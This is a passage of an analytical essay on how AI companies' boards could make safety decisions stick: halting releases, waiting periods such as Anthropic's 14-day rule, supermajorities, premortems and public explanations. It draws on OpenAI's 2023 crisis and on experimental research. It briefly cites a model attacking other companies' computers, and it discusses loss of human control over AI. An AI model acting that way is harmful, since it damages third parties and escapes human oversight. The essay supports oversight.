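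Anthropic's trust is better suited to a longer disagreement about the company's direction. Its trustees, who own no shares and do not sit on the board, can replace most of the directors over months or years. OpenAI's nonprofit formally has more power, since it appoints every director of the company. But the nonprofit's directors would mostly be voting to remove themselves or colleagues who serve with them on both boards.

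Sharma proposes requiring anyone who overrides a pause to identify themselves and record their reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later". At either company, this rule would make it harder to weaken a pause quietly and would give a court or an attorney general a record to examine, though it would not stop a determined executive from going ahead.

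### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other leading American developers have simpler structures. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and xAI to SpaceX, while Meta develops its models itself. None has a publicly known trust or nonprofit that can choose the parent company's directors. Managers decide whether to release a model, and the parent's board can overrule them.

In all three cases, founders hold most of the shareholder votes, so they can replace the board. Shareholders can sue under ordinary company law, but no charity regulator supervises the companies' missions. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, partly fills this gap. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it penalizes them if they break their own framework.

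A founder with this much control can make a cautious decision last, because investors cannot vote him out for it. If Mark Zuckerberg paused training at Meta, shareholders who objected could do little except sell. But if Meta's directors paused training against his wishes, he could use his votes to replace them, and the new board could resume it.

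## Do waiting periods protect a decision?

A company's rules can control how quickly a decision is made as well as who makes it. No rule on timing slowed OpenAI's directors in 2023 when they dismissed Altman or when they reinstated him.

A waiting period is a fixed minimum time between two steps. A board could wait before it decides, so directors can check the evidence. It could wait between the decision and the announcement to prepare staff and a successor. It could also bar itself from reversing a decision until some time has passed.

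### What a short delay changes

Economists have studied delay with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject very low offers, even though they would get more money by accepting.

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students play in pairs, with one student offering the other a share of ten euros. Some recipients answered as soon as they saw the offer, while others first spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire. Nobody who answered at once accepted an offer of one euro, compared with 66% of those who waited. For offers of two euros, 16% of those who answered at once accepted, compared with 75% of those who waited. The questionnaire's topic (favourite colours, puzzles or social justice) made no difference, so the pause itself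 seems to have mattered. However, each condition had only 42 pairs, and few of them involved such low offers, so these percentages describe a small number of people.

In *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, Schmitz, Roider and Oechssler tested a 24-hour wait in a large internet experiment. The wait reduced rejections of offers when players were dividing lottery tickets for several large prizes, but not when they were dividing ordinary sums of cash. Haste appears to increase rejections. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite an experiment in which people with little time to decide accepted fewer unfair offers than people with more.

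Waiting therefore seems to make people less willing to pay to punish somebody. That could help a safety decision if employees are angry about it, because some who would have resigned immediately may accept it a week later. But the directors also face an ultimatum when staff threaten to leave unless the board backs down. If the directors respond to delay as the students did, waiting overnight could make them more likely to give in.

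These experiments tested individuals, and a group can waste extra time. A longer meeting would have helped the Dutch board members who missed the best candidate only if they had used it to share what each of them knew. Similarly, a board gains little from waiting two weeks if it then just rereads the same memo.

### Imagining that the decision has already failed

A group can use the time before a decision to run a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised. The leader describes the plan and then tells the group to imagine that it has failed spectacularly. Each person works alone to write down reasons for the failure, the group collects them one at a time, and the leader changes the plan to address them.

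The idea of a premortem draws on an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), who found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes this as a 30% improvement in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that this overstates the result, because the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

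Later studies are more directly useful. The same review describes an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo, and an expert panel scored their answers. The teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the teams that brainstormed, and they suggested better changes to the plan.

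In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence across four studies with 2,345 people. But participants tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely than others to do anything to improve their results. They were working alone on tasks such as predicting basketball results, so a board might do better.

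Before they dismissed Altman, OpenAI's directors could have held a premortem by supposing that he was back in his job a week later and asking why. They would probably have thought of mass resignations, and perhaps of an interim chief executive who changed sides. Gandhi's result suggests that they might then have blamed disloyal staff instead of their own thin evidence. To avoid this, a chair can ask members to pair each reason with something the board could do about it before the vote. The exercise takes less than an hour, so even a board that has to act quickly has time for it.

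### How long can a board keep a secret?

Longer waits before an announcement give news more time to leak, and the people who stand to lose can then organise before the board is ready. Suppose that each person who knows about a plan has a probability q of leaking it on any given day, independently of the others. If n people know for d days, the chance that the secret holds is

(1 − q)ⁿᵈ

If each person has a 1% chance of leaking a secret on any given day, the probability that four people keep it for four days is 0.99¹⁶, or about 0.85. For six people over fourteen days, it is 0.99⁸⁴, or about 0.43.

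The exponent is the number of person-days, so telling twice as many people is as risky as waiting twice as long. At a 1% risk per person per day, a leak becomes more likely than not after 69 person-days. Combining a long wait with wide consultation is therefore risky, but a board can do much of the work in a small group and tell the others late. If twelve people know for eleven days, the chance of avoiding a leak is 27%. If four people prepare for ten days and bring in the other eight only on the eleventh, the chance is 59%.

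The 1% figure is invented, and the true risk varies from person to person. An executive who thinks the plan is a disaster is much more likely to reveal it than a director who proposed it. If each person's daily risk of revealing the plan is 3% instead of 1%, the chance that six people keep it secret for fourteen days falls from 43% to 8%.

A leak also damages some decisions more than others. A chief executive who learns of a plan to dismiss him can lobby directors or try to replace them. A board that is considering halting a release after an alarming test loses less if engineers learn of the meeting, because many of them will already know about the test. It may even gain, because it can question them openly.

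A fixed waiting period is safer when it delays a risky step than when it delays a cautious one. If a company must wait before releasing a model, the public can't use it while the directors think. But the danger continues if the board must wait before it can halt a model that is already in use.

### Voting twice

Some constitutions make lawmakers vote twice. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment two times in identical words, with a general election in between. The bill must also normally reach the chamber at least nine months before that election. A majority formed in anger or fear therefore has to last through the delay and the election to change the constitution.

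A company could apply the same idea to reversals, for example by requiring two votes, fourteen days apart, to lift a halt or reinstate a dismissed executive. Suppose temporary pressure would produce a majority for reversal on 30% of days. If the votes are far enough apart that the pressure at one is unrelated to the pressure at the other, both will pass only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). A reversal backed by a sound argument should pass both times, because the argument will be just as good two weeks later.

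The calculation fails if the pressure lasts. Microsoft could have kept its offer to OpenAI's staff open for two weeks, and a second vote would have been held under much the same threat as the first. Companies also have no equivalent of a general election between the two votes. Shareholders or trustees could replace directors in the interval, but they might do so either because they had seen new evidence or because they disliked the decision.

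### Waiting before a reversal

The wait before a reversal doesn't depend on secrecy, because everyone already knows about the decision. It also gives directors time for steps that WilmerHale criticised OpenAI's board for skipping, such as hearing the other side. WilmerHale's inquiry took about three months, so a board couldn't be as thorough in fourteen days, but it could interview the main witnesses and show its evidence to the new chief executive.

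The company has to survive until the waiting period ends. If 3% of the remaining staff left each day, a company would still have 65% of them after two weeks but only 16% after two months. Customers and lenders might leave as well. A rule that prevented OpenAI's directors from reversing themselves before 1 December 2023 would have made the employees' threat less useful, because the directors could not have reinstated Altman that week. It would also have forced the employees to choose between waiting and going to Microsoft. Toner found their threat credible, so the directors might have kept their decision and lost most of the company's staff.

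Companies can go on selling their existing models during a long pause in training, which makes them more likely to survive it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a company pausing alone should move its researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. He also suggests that the company define the pause around its existing teams, which would disrupt other work less than a definition negotiated with rivals. Both steps would give staff a reason to stay.

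A fixed wait can also prolong a mistake. If a laboratory finds on the second day that the test behind a halt was faulty, the company loses twelve more days of sales under a fourteen-day rule. That loss is usually tolerable, but a longer wait loses more, so a wait of several months would need an exception for new evidence. People who want a reversal for other reasons would then try to use the exception.

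### Emergencies

A board can't deliberate for two weeks while a model is breaking into other companies' computers, but it can stop first and deliberate afterwards, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. A temporary stop needs much less evidence than a permanent one, because a mistaken temporary stop loses days of work rather than a whole product.

The rules must specify what happens when the temporary stop expires. If it lapses unless the board confirms it, anyone who wants the model running again only has to delay the meeting or divide the directors. The drug law that Frances Kelsey worked under had a similar weakness, because a drug was approved automatically if the regulator did not respond within 60 days. If the stop continues until a majority votes to lift it, the model stays off while the board is divided. This default is safer, but it gives considerable power to whoever can order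 a stop, so a company might reasonably ask them for written reasons within a day or two.

Some emergencies require a developer to use a new model right away. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a mandatory wait before a developer can use a new model internally for anything except safety testing. In an emergency, an outside auditor could release one named version early, for example if that version contains a fix for a model that is already causing damage. The developer could use it only to respond to that incident, and a standards body would later confirm or revoke the permission.

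When the decision concerns a chief executive, the temporary step is paid leave during an investigation. Leave commits the board to less than dismissal does, and the board can interview witnesses openly. But an executive on leave can still call employees and investors, and the company still needs an interim leader the staff trust.

### Anthropic's fourteen days

In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which in turn help build even better ones.

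Amodei has proposed a law requiring the whole industry to wait longer than Anthropic now does, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A government agency could increase the wait substantially. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competition, and reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

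Forecasters have estimated how much time these waits would gain. Lifland assumes that companies apply the wait to every small improvement in their models, starting in January 2027. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
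|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait with the help of the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had earlier hoped for "an extra year or two". Both sets of estimates use models from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also calls his own figures highly uncertain.

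In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that humans lose control after six more generations of Claude and that no progress happens during the waits. Even then, he calculates, the rule gains only 84 days (6 × 14). He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. Lifland would also like a longer wait, but he sees some value in practising the technique before it matters more.

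The rule has an advantage over a one-off pause in sustaining caution, because each finished model is delayed by default and anyone in a hurry has to argue for an exception. But Anthropic wrote the rule and can end the experiment whenever it likes. Managers could also quietly weaken the rule by deciding that a new model does not advance the frontier, or by describing capabilities research as safety work.

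Annawang's proposal would make that harder. The wait would start only once the developer sent the auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the exact version of the model. The developer would have to wait again for any version substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and would pay a penalty for wrongly claiming an exemption. The minimum wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults take longer to find, such as those that appear when many copies of a model work together.

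## When does a supermajority help?

A company can also require a supermajority, a voting threshold above one half, such as two thirds or four fifths. Its effect depends on which decision it applies to. If four of five directors must agree to halt a release, any two can let it go ahead, but if four of five must agree to lift a halt, any two can keep it in force.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 with four votes out of six. A four-fifths rule for dismissing a chief executive would have required a fifth vote, and the only other directors were Altman himself and Brockman. A high threshold for acting would therefore have made the dismissal impossible, but a high threshold for reversing it would at least have helped the directors who wanted it to last.

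Boards are so small that the same fraction can have quite different effects. The table shows how many votes each rule requires.

| Directors | Ordinary majority | Two thirds | Four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

On a four-person board, like OpenAI's once Altman and Brockman were off it, a two-thirds rule adds nothing to an ordinary majority, because both require three votes. The rule's effect also depends on whether the company counts all directors or only those at the meeting. If four of seven directors attend and only they are counted, three votes are enough to meet a two-thirds rule.

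### How many votes should a halt need?

As with the burden of proof, directors should stop a model when the probability of serious harm is above C / (C + H), where C is the cost of a needless stop and H the cost of a missed harm. To turn this into a number of votes, a board can treat each director's opinion as a piece of evidence. Suppose that five directors start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each then examines the evidence independently and reaches the right answer 70% of the time. Every director who judges the model dangerous multiplies the odds by 7/3, and every director who judges it safe divides them by the same amount. If k of the five judge it dangerous, the odds become

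(1/4) × (7/3)²ᵏ⁻⁵

| Directors who judge the model dangerous | Probability that it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 95% |

If a missed harm would be 19 times as bad as a needless stop, a halt is justified once the chance of danger reaches 5%, so two votes out of five are enough to halt. Under majority rule, the same board would release a model that had a 10% chance of being dangerous. Requiring four votes for a halt makes sense only if a needless stop is at least 0.6 times as bad as a missed harm.

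The number of votes a halt should need depends on what the directors believed at the start. If they had started at 10% instead of 20%, two alarmed directors would bring the probability to only 4.5%, and a halt should need three. A company that fixes the number of votes in advance is implicitly guessing how dangerous its future models will be.

### Why unanimity can backfire

Under the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently, a majority is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. A majority of five people who are each right 70% of the time is right 84% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. If members are more likely to be wrong than right, a majority is less accurate than any one member. When each of the five is right only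 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, requiring unanimity looks safer than majority rule. If five jurors with 70% accuracy vote for what they believe, they will unanimously convict an innocent defendant only 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵).

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed why jurors might not vote that way. Under unanimity, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if everybody else votes to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt can reason that, if their vote matters, the four other jurors have seen signs of guilt. That evidence outweighs one person's doubt, so the juror votes to convict. But if every doubter always did this, the votes would contain no information and this reasoning would fail. In equilibrium, doubters therefore vote to convict some of the time.

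For five jurors who are each 70% accurate, start from even odds and consider both mistakes equally bad, the model implies that a doubter votes to convict 58% of the time. The jury then convicts 18% of innocent defendants and acquits 49% of guilty ones. Under majority rule, both error rates would be 16%, so unanimity does worse even at protecting the innocent. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later theoretical paper, calls a related result the "Jury Paradox": under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant does not approach zero as the jury grows.

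A board that requires unanimity to lift a halt could have the same problem. A director who still thinks the model is dangerous may vote to restart because she assumes that four colleagues can't all be wrong. Each of the four may be making the same assumption about the others.

But the effect is much weaker among cautious people. If the five jurors convict only when they are at least 90% sure of guilt, the same model implies that they convict 0.4% of innocent defendants. Directors who consider a disaster far worse than a delay would similarly be slow to set aside their own doubts.

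*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Each person received a private clue that was usually correct, and the group then voted by majority rule or unanimity. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own clue indicated innocence, much as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

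Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which people make mistakes, especially when a mistake does them little harm. A single vote to acquit, for a good reason or a bad one, prevents a unanimous conviction. In the earlier theory, jurors calculate perfectly, so it left out this extra protection. Real directors also make mistakes, and a unanimity rule for restarting would often keep a halt in force, whether the halt was sound or mistaken, because somebody was stubborn or confused.

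Discussion may also make unanimity work better. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added mistrials and communication between jurors to the model, and found that jurors then generally have reason to vote honestly and that unanimity performs well. Directors can talk to one another, so his version is closer to a real board. But it relies on people sharing what they know, which groups often fail to do, and Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". Voting one at a time doesn't help in theory either. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* notes that Dekel and Piccione derived the same odd predictions for jurors who vote in sequence.

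### When directors change their minds together

Jury theorems are about reaching a decision, while a supermajority requirement for reversals is meant to keep a decision in place when some of the people who made it become afraid to stand by it.

If five directors have voted to halt a model and each independently has a 40% chance of switching sides under pressure, the chance that at least three switch is 32%, and the chance that at least four switch is 9%. Requiring four votes instead of three to reverse the halt therefore makes a reversal much less likely.

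But directors in a crisis read the same letter from staff and take calls from the same investors. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a shock that affects all of them, such as a rival's offer to hire the whole workforce. Each director has a 90% chance of switching if the shock happens and about a 19% chance if it doesn't, so the average is still 40%.

| | At least three switch | At least four switch | All five switch |
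|---|---|---|---|
| Directors switch independently | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| Directors may face a shared shock | 33% | 28% | 18% |

The higher threshold now lowers the chance of reversal by only five percentage points, compared with 23 when the directors switch independently. Even a unanimity rule fails almost one time in five. A supermajority protects a decision against directors who waver for separate reasons, but a successful backlash usually gives them all the same reason to switch.

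A large majority can itself be a warning. In the second row of the table, if exactly three directors switch, there is a 42% chance that the shock has occurred, but if four or five switch, it almost certainly has. The paper *When Consensus Acquits* argues similarly that courts whose judges may have been captured by an outside interest should distrust a unanimous conviction, because captured judges would produce one too. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, had a rule that a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict.

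A board would be mistaken to copy the Sanhedrin and ignore unanimous votes, because conclusive evidence also persuades everyone at once. If a laboratory proves that the test behind a halt was faulty, all five directors should vote to restart. Either a proof or a threat can produce enough votes to meet any threshold, so a board that suddenly agrees to restart needs to establish which one changed the votes.

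OpenAI's crisis fits the second row of the table better than the first. But the other three directors could still outvote Sutskever after he changed sides, so a supermajority rule would not have helped them at that point.

Those three gave way because they expected the staff to leave. A unanimity rule for reinstating Altman would have let any one director block his return, but the company would then have lost nearly all its employees.

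### Easy to stop, hard to restart

If a needless stop does little damage and a missed harm does a lot, a company can let a few people stop a model and require many to restart it. The main risk in making it easy to stop a model is false alarms. Suppose each of five directors independently has a 5% chance of wanting to stop a safe model and a 70% chance of recognizing a dangerous one.

| Votes needed to stop | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models stopped |
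|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 2% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84% |

Requiring a second director to agree removes about nine tenths of the false alarms and misses few dangerous models. Requiring a third adds little benefit and misses many more dangerous models. The two-vote rule works less well if directors rely on the same briefing, because a flaw in the briefing can mislead all of them.

If restarting took four votes out of five, the same two directors could stop a model and keep it stopped for as long as they liked, against the wishes of the other three. In general, if a restart needs r votes on a board of n, a group of n − r + 1 can block it. A company may accept such a veto for a pause of a few weeks, but probably not for one that could bankrupt it.

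One compromise is to let two directors order a short halt but require a majority to extend it. The supermajority requirement for restarting would then apply only to halts that most of the board had supported. This gives up some caution, since two worried directors could no longer prolong a halt on their own, but staff and investors are more likely to accept a long halt if most directors voted for it.

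People who want a restart can also keep asking for new votes. If votes are independent and each has a 9% chance that four of five directors switch, the chance that at least one of five votes succeeds is 37%, compared with 85% under majority rule. A supermajority therefore loses much of its value unless the company limits how often the board can reconsider, for example by requiring new evidence or a minimum interval between votes.

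Opponents of a halt may find it easier to change the supermajority rule than to meet it. If an ordinary majority can amend the bylaw that requires four votes, three directors can abolish the requirement and then lift the halt, perhaps at the same meeting. Under Delaware law, if a company's charter requires a larger vote than usual for some action, the company can change that provision only by the same larger vote. Bylaws don't get this protection automatically, so the requirement is safer in the charter. Even there, it will not stop whoever appoints the directors from replacing them with people who want to lift the halt.

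### The price of entrenching a mistake

A high threshold for reversals also makes it harder to correct an error. Suppose that a board has halted a safe model because of a faulty test, and that each of its five directors has a 70% chance of recognising this when the engineers explain it. The board will then lift the halt 84% of the time if it needs a simple majority, but only 53% of the time if it needs four votes.

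By the earlier calculation, the four-vote rule cuts the chance of an unjustified reversal by 23 percentage points when directors waver independently, but by only five when they may face a shared shock. In both cases it also makes a justified reversal 31 points less likely. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how often the board's halts are mistaken and how bad a mistaken one is. With a shared shock, it is worth having only if a missed harm would be many times worse than a needless stop, or if mistaken halts are rare.

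Research on corporate takeovers gives another reason for caution. In *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009) studied 24 provisions that seem to protect directors and managers from shareholders. They found that six of these accounted for the link between such provisions and low company value. Three of the six were supermajority requirements for approving mergers, amending the charter and amending the bylaws. The more of the six a company had, the lower the market value of its assets tended to be relative to their book value.

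Bebchuk and colleagues caution that low value may lead companies to adopt these provisions, rather than the other way round, because managers of struggling companies have more reason to fear removal. However, companies with more of the provisions in 1990 were worth less about a decade later, even after allowing for their value in 1990, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

They also found that, between 1990 and 2003, an investor could have earned about 7% a year in abnormal returns by buying companies with none of the six and betting against those with five or six. In *Learning and the Disappearing Association Between Governance and Returns*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2013) argue that this opportunity disappeared after the 1990s because investors learned to tell well-governed companies from badly governed ones. Once share prices reflect bad governance, buyers no longer lose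 from it unexpectedly, so the disappearance of these returns does not show that the provisions had become harmless.

Cremers, Masconale and Sepe, in *Commitment and Entrenchment in Corporate Governance*, challenged the main finding with data on 2,186 American companies from 1978 to 2008. They divided the six provisions into those that need shareholders' approval and those that a board can usually adopt alone, then tracked companies' value as their provisions changed. Each additional provision that needed shareholders' approval was associated with a 3% higher company value, while each additional provision that a board could usually adopt alone was associated with a 2.6% lower value. They argue that protection agreed by shareholders and directors lets directors pursue long-term projects without fear of removal after one bad year.

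Their evidence on supermajorities in particular is weak. Thresholds for charter changes and mergers were associated with higher company value, and thresholds for bylaw changes with lower value, but none of these links was statistically significant once they allowed for the similarity of a company's figures from year to year. Their account of why bylaw thresholds might do harm is still useful. In most companies the directors can change the bylaws alone, while shareholders who want to undo the change may need as much as 90% or 95% of the votes. A Delaware court found in *Chesapeake v. Shore* that even a two-thirds requirement made it practically impossible for outside shareholders to remove defences that managers had put in the bylaws.

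A rule that lets two directors stop a model but requires four to restart it likewise makes one side's decision easy to take and hard for the other side to undo. If Cremers and colleagues are right, such a rule is more likely to do good when the people it binds have agreed to it beforehand. An AI company could ask its shareholders, or whoever else controls the vote, to approve the thresholds before any model is in dispute.

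Neither study can show how such a rule would work at an AI company. Both measure success by financial value, which a public benefit corporation may have to sacrifice for safety, and both concern votes by shareholders rather than directors. They also exclude companies with more than one class of voting shares, a group that would now include Anthropic.

A company can reduce the risk of entrenchment by lowering the threshold over time. It might require four votes out of five to lift a halt in the first month and three after that. The extra vote is most useful in the first few weeks, when directors know least and some may panic for reasons of their own. Later they will have had time to rerun the tests, and a director who still wants to continue the halt should be able to persuade two others.

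## Does it help to prepare a public explanation?

A voting rule can keep a halt in force, but it doesn't give staff and investors a reason to accept the halt. A public rationale, which the board writes before the announcement and intends to publish, is meant to do that. Drafting it may expose weak reasoning while directors can still change their minds. The finished text gives managers and other allies something accurate to repeat, and it can reach people before the decision's opponents have spread their own account.

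Most of the evidence comes from ordinary workplaces, where people were reacting to layoffs, pay cuts or refused requests. An explanation will probably help directors facing a staff revolt less than these studies suggest, because their staff may have millions of dollars at stake and another job to go to.

### Explaining bad news

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, combined results from 54 groups of people and found that explanations made decisions seem fairer and improved how people responded to them. Employees who received an adequate explanation for an unpleasant decision were about 43% less likely to retaliate, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*. Explanations helped most after bad outcomes and when money, relationships or moral principles were at stake, all of which could apply when an AI company halts a release.

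The kind of explanation also matters. In an excuse, managers admit that an outcome is bad but deny responsibility for it. In a justification, they accept responsibility but argue that the decision was right, or less harmful than it looks. Shaw and colleagues found that excuses worked better. They reason that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened. A believable excuse shows that the manager had no alternative, while a justification leads people to judge whether the manager's goal was worth the harm.

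This is awkward for a board, because halting a model is a choice. Directors can honestly offer something closer to an excuse if the model exceeded a limit the company had already published, because they can say that the company's policy required the halt. But hiding behind a rule has a drawback. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) describes an experiment in which people imagined a manager refusing their request. When he shifted responsibility to others, they found him more likeable but a weaker leader.

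A poor explanation can be worse than none. In another experiment that Bobocel and Zdaniuk review, some people received a bad outcome with a polite but empty message or apology. They thought the outcome less fair, and suspected manipulation more, than people who received no message. In 2023 OpenAI's directors gave one abstract reason for dismissing Altman and no example, so their statement may have harmed them more than giving no reason would have. But one experiment is only a rough guide to a revolt by 700 employees.

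Explanations work better when they describe in detail why and how managers reached the decision, and when the person giving them shows concern for the people affected. Yet managers often explain least when employees most need to hear from them, because they feel bad, want to avoid blame or fear a lawsuit. Business students who imagined that their own mismanagement had caused a layoff said they would spend less time explaining it than students who imagined an outside cause. A board that drafts its explanation before announcing a decision does so before most of these feelings set in.

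In many of the workplace surveys, researchers simply asked employees whether the explanation was adequate. Employees who already accept a decision probably rate the explanation more favorably, which would make explanations look more effective than they are. The experiments avoid this problem, but their stakes are usually low.

### Fair process matters most to the losers

Explanations are one part of a fair process. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 groups of people and found that the fairness of the process affected people's reactions more when a decision went against them. In one experiment they describe, participants did a clerical task and then had a chance to steal money. They stole the most when the experimenter both underpaid them and treated them unfairly.

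In *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity*, Brockner, Konovsky and colleagues (1994) studied people who had lost their jobs, people who knew they soon would, and people who had kept theirs while colleagues left. The more harmful people judged the outcome, the worse they reacted, but only if they thought the process was unfair.

If this result carries over to AI companies, people might tolerate even an expensive halt if the board decided on it fairly. However, Brockner and Wiesenfeld tabulate only studies in which process and outcome had a statistically significant combined effect. Their review is therefore good evidence that the pattern is consistent where it appears, but weaker evidence of how common it is.

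Fair process also includes using accurate information, setting aside self-interest, hearing the people affected and letting them correct mistakes. A board can report these steps in its rationale, but writing one doesn't replace them. For example, OpenAI's directors could not truthfully have written in November 2023 that they had heard Altman's side.

### Getting in first

People who hear a false account first often keep relying on it after they learn that it is wrong. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In the classic demonstration, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet held paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still blamed the paint or gas when asked, for example, why there was so much smoke. The correction worked better when it included another cause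 for the fire, such as arson.

The finding suggests that if employees first hear a dismissal described as a coup, a denial won't be enough. The board also has to tell them what happened, and it can do that quickly only if it has already written the explanation.

Researchers have also studied "stealing thunder", or revealing bad news about oneself before somebody else does. In the main experiment in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024), 201 students read about a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. They rated his trustworthiness from 1 to 9.

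| Who revealed the donation | Average trust |
|---|---|
| An oversight committee | 3.8 |
| The politician | 4.8 |
| The politician, who also explained why he was coming forward | 5.6 |
| The politician, who also explained how his team had found the problem | 5.7 |

Across six experiments with 1,573 students, the benefits for trust were consistent but modest. The wrongdoer did not seem more expert when he explained why he had come forward or how he had found the problem.

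A board can treat the weaknesses in its own case the same way. If the vote was divided or the alarming test has known faults, opponents will probably find out, so the directors may as well disclose it themselves. They can also explain how the danger was discovered, even when they cannot yet describe it fully.

Two other studies suggest that this will help only a little. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that when a company already had a good reputation, consumers reacted the same way whether the company or someone else disclosed the bad news. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that early disclosure worked when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them, but employees reading a board's defence of its own decision will be well aware that it is meant to persuade them.

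The evidence on speed is mixed too. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a study of customers who had complained to companies. Customers who were satisfied with how quickly they got an explanation were happier with it, but the company's actual speed made no measurable difference. Those customers weren't hearing a rival account from a popular chief executive while they waited, so speed probably matters more in a boardroom crisis.

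### Who passes the explanation on

Employees judge an explanation partly by who gives it and who believes it. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report a survey of nurses at a hospital that was changing how they worked. Nurses were more likely to accept management's reasons if they trusted the hospital and if their co-workers accepted those reasons. In a study of a restructuring, employees who first heard about the layoffs from their own manager thought the process fairer than those who heard another way, including from the official announcement. The difference was greatest among people who had got on well with that manager 15 months earlier.

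These are correlations, and a manager who talks to staff early may also treat them better in other ways. Still, they suggest that team leaders should get the rationale about an hour before everyone else, which gives them time to read it and ask questions and adds little risk of a leak.

Allies also have to be willing to repeat the explanation, and Murati was not, even after hearing the directors' full case against Altman.

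### What publication did to the Federal Reserve

A board that plans to publish its reasons must also decide how much of its discussion to reveal. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, provides unusually good evidence on this. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had recorded its meetings since the 1970s so that staff could write the minutes. Members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes first and kept the transcripts. The Fed agreed to publish them, and to publish transcripts of future meetings after five years.

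Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this warning by comparing meetings before and after the change, from 1989 to 1997. Once members knew that the public would eventually read their words, they were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. Their votes, which had always been public, did not change. Meade and Stasavage take this as further evidence that publication, rather than a change in the economy, made members more cautious in discussion.

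Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the transcripts from the same period. The meetings became more scripted and better prepared after the change. When members discussed what to do about interest rates, they asked 29% fewer questions and made 16% fewer separate statements, but spoke 30% more words and cited 45% more numbers.

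Changes in the economy or in how staff edited the transcripts could explain some of those differences. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with experienced ones. In discussions of the state of the economy, which members prepare for, the newer members used more numbers and covered more topics. In the less scripted debate on policy, they interrupted less and used less dissenting language. Yet they gained influence over which topics their colleagues, especially Greenspan, discussed. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as the loss of open disagreement.

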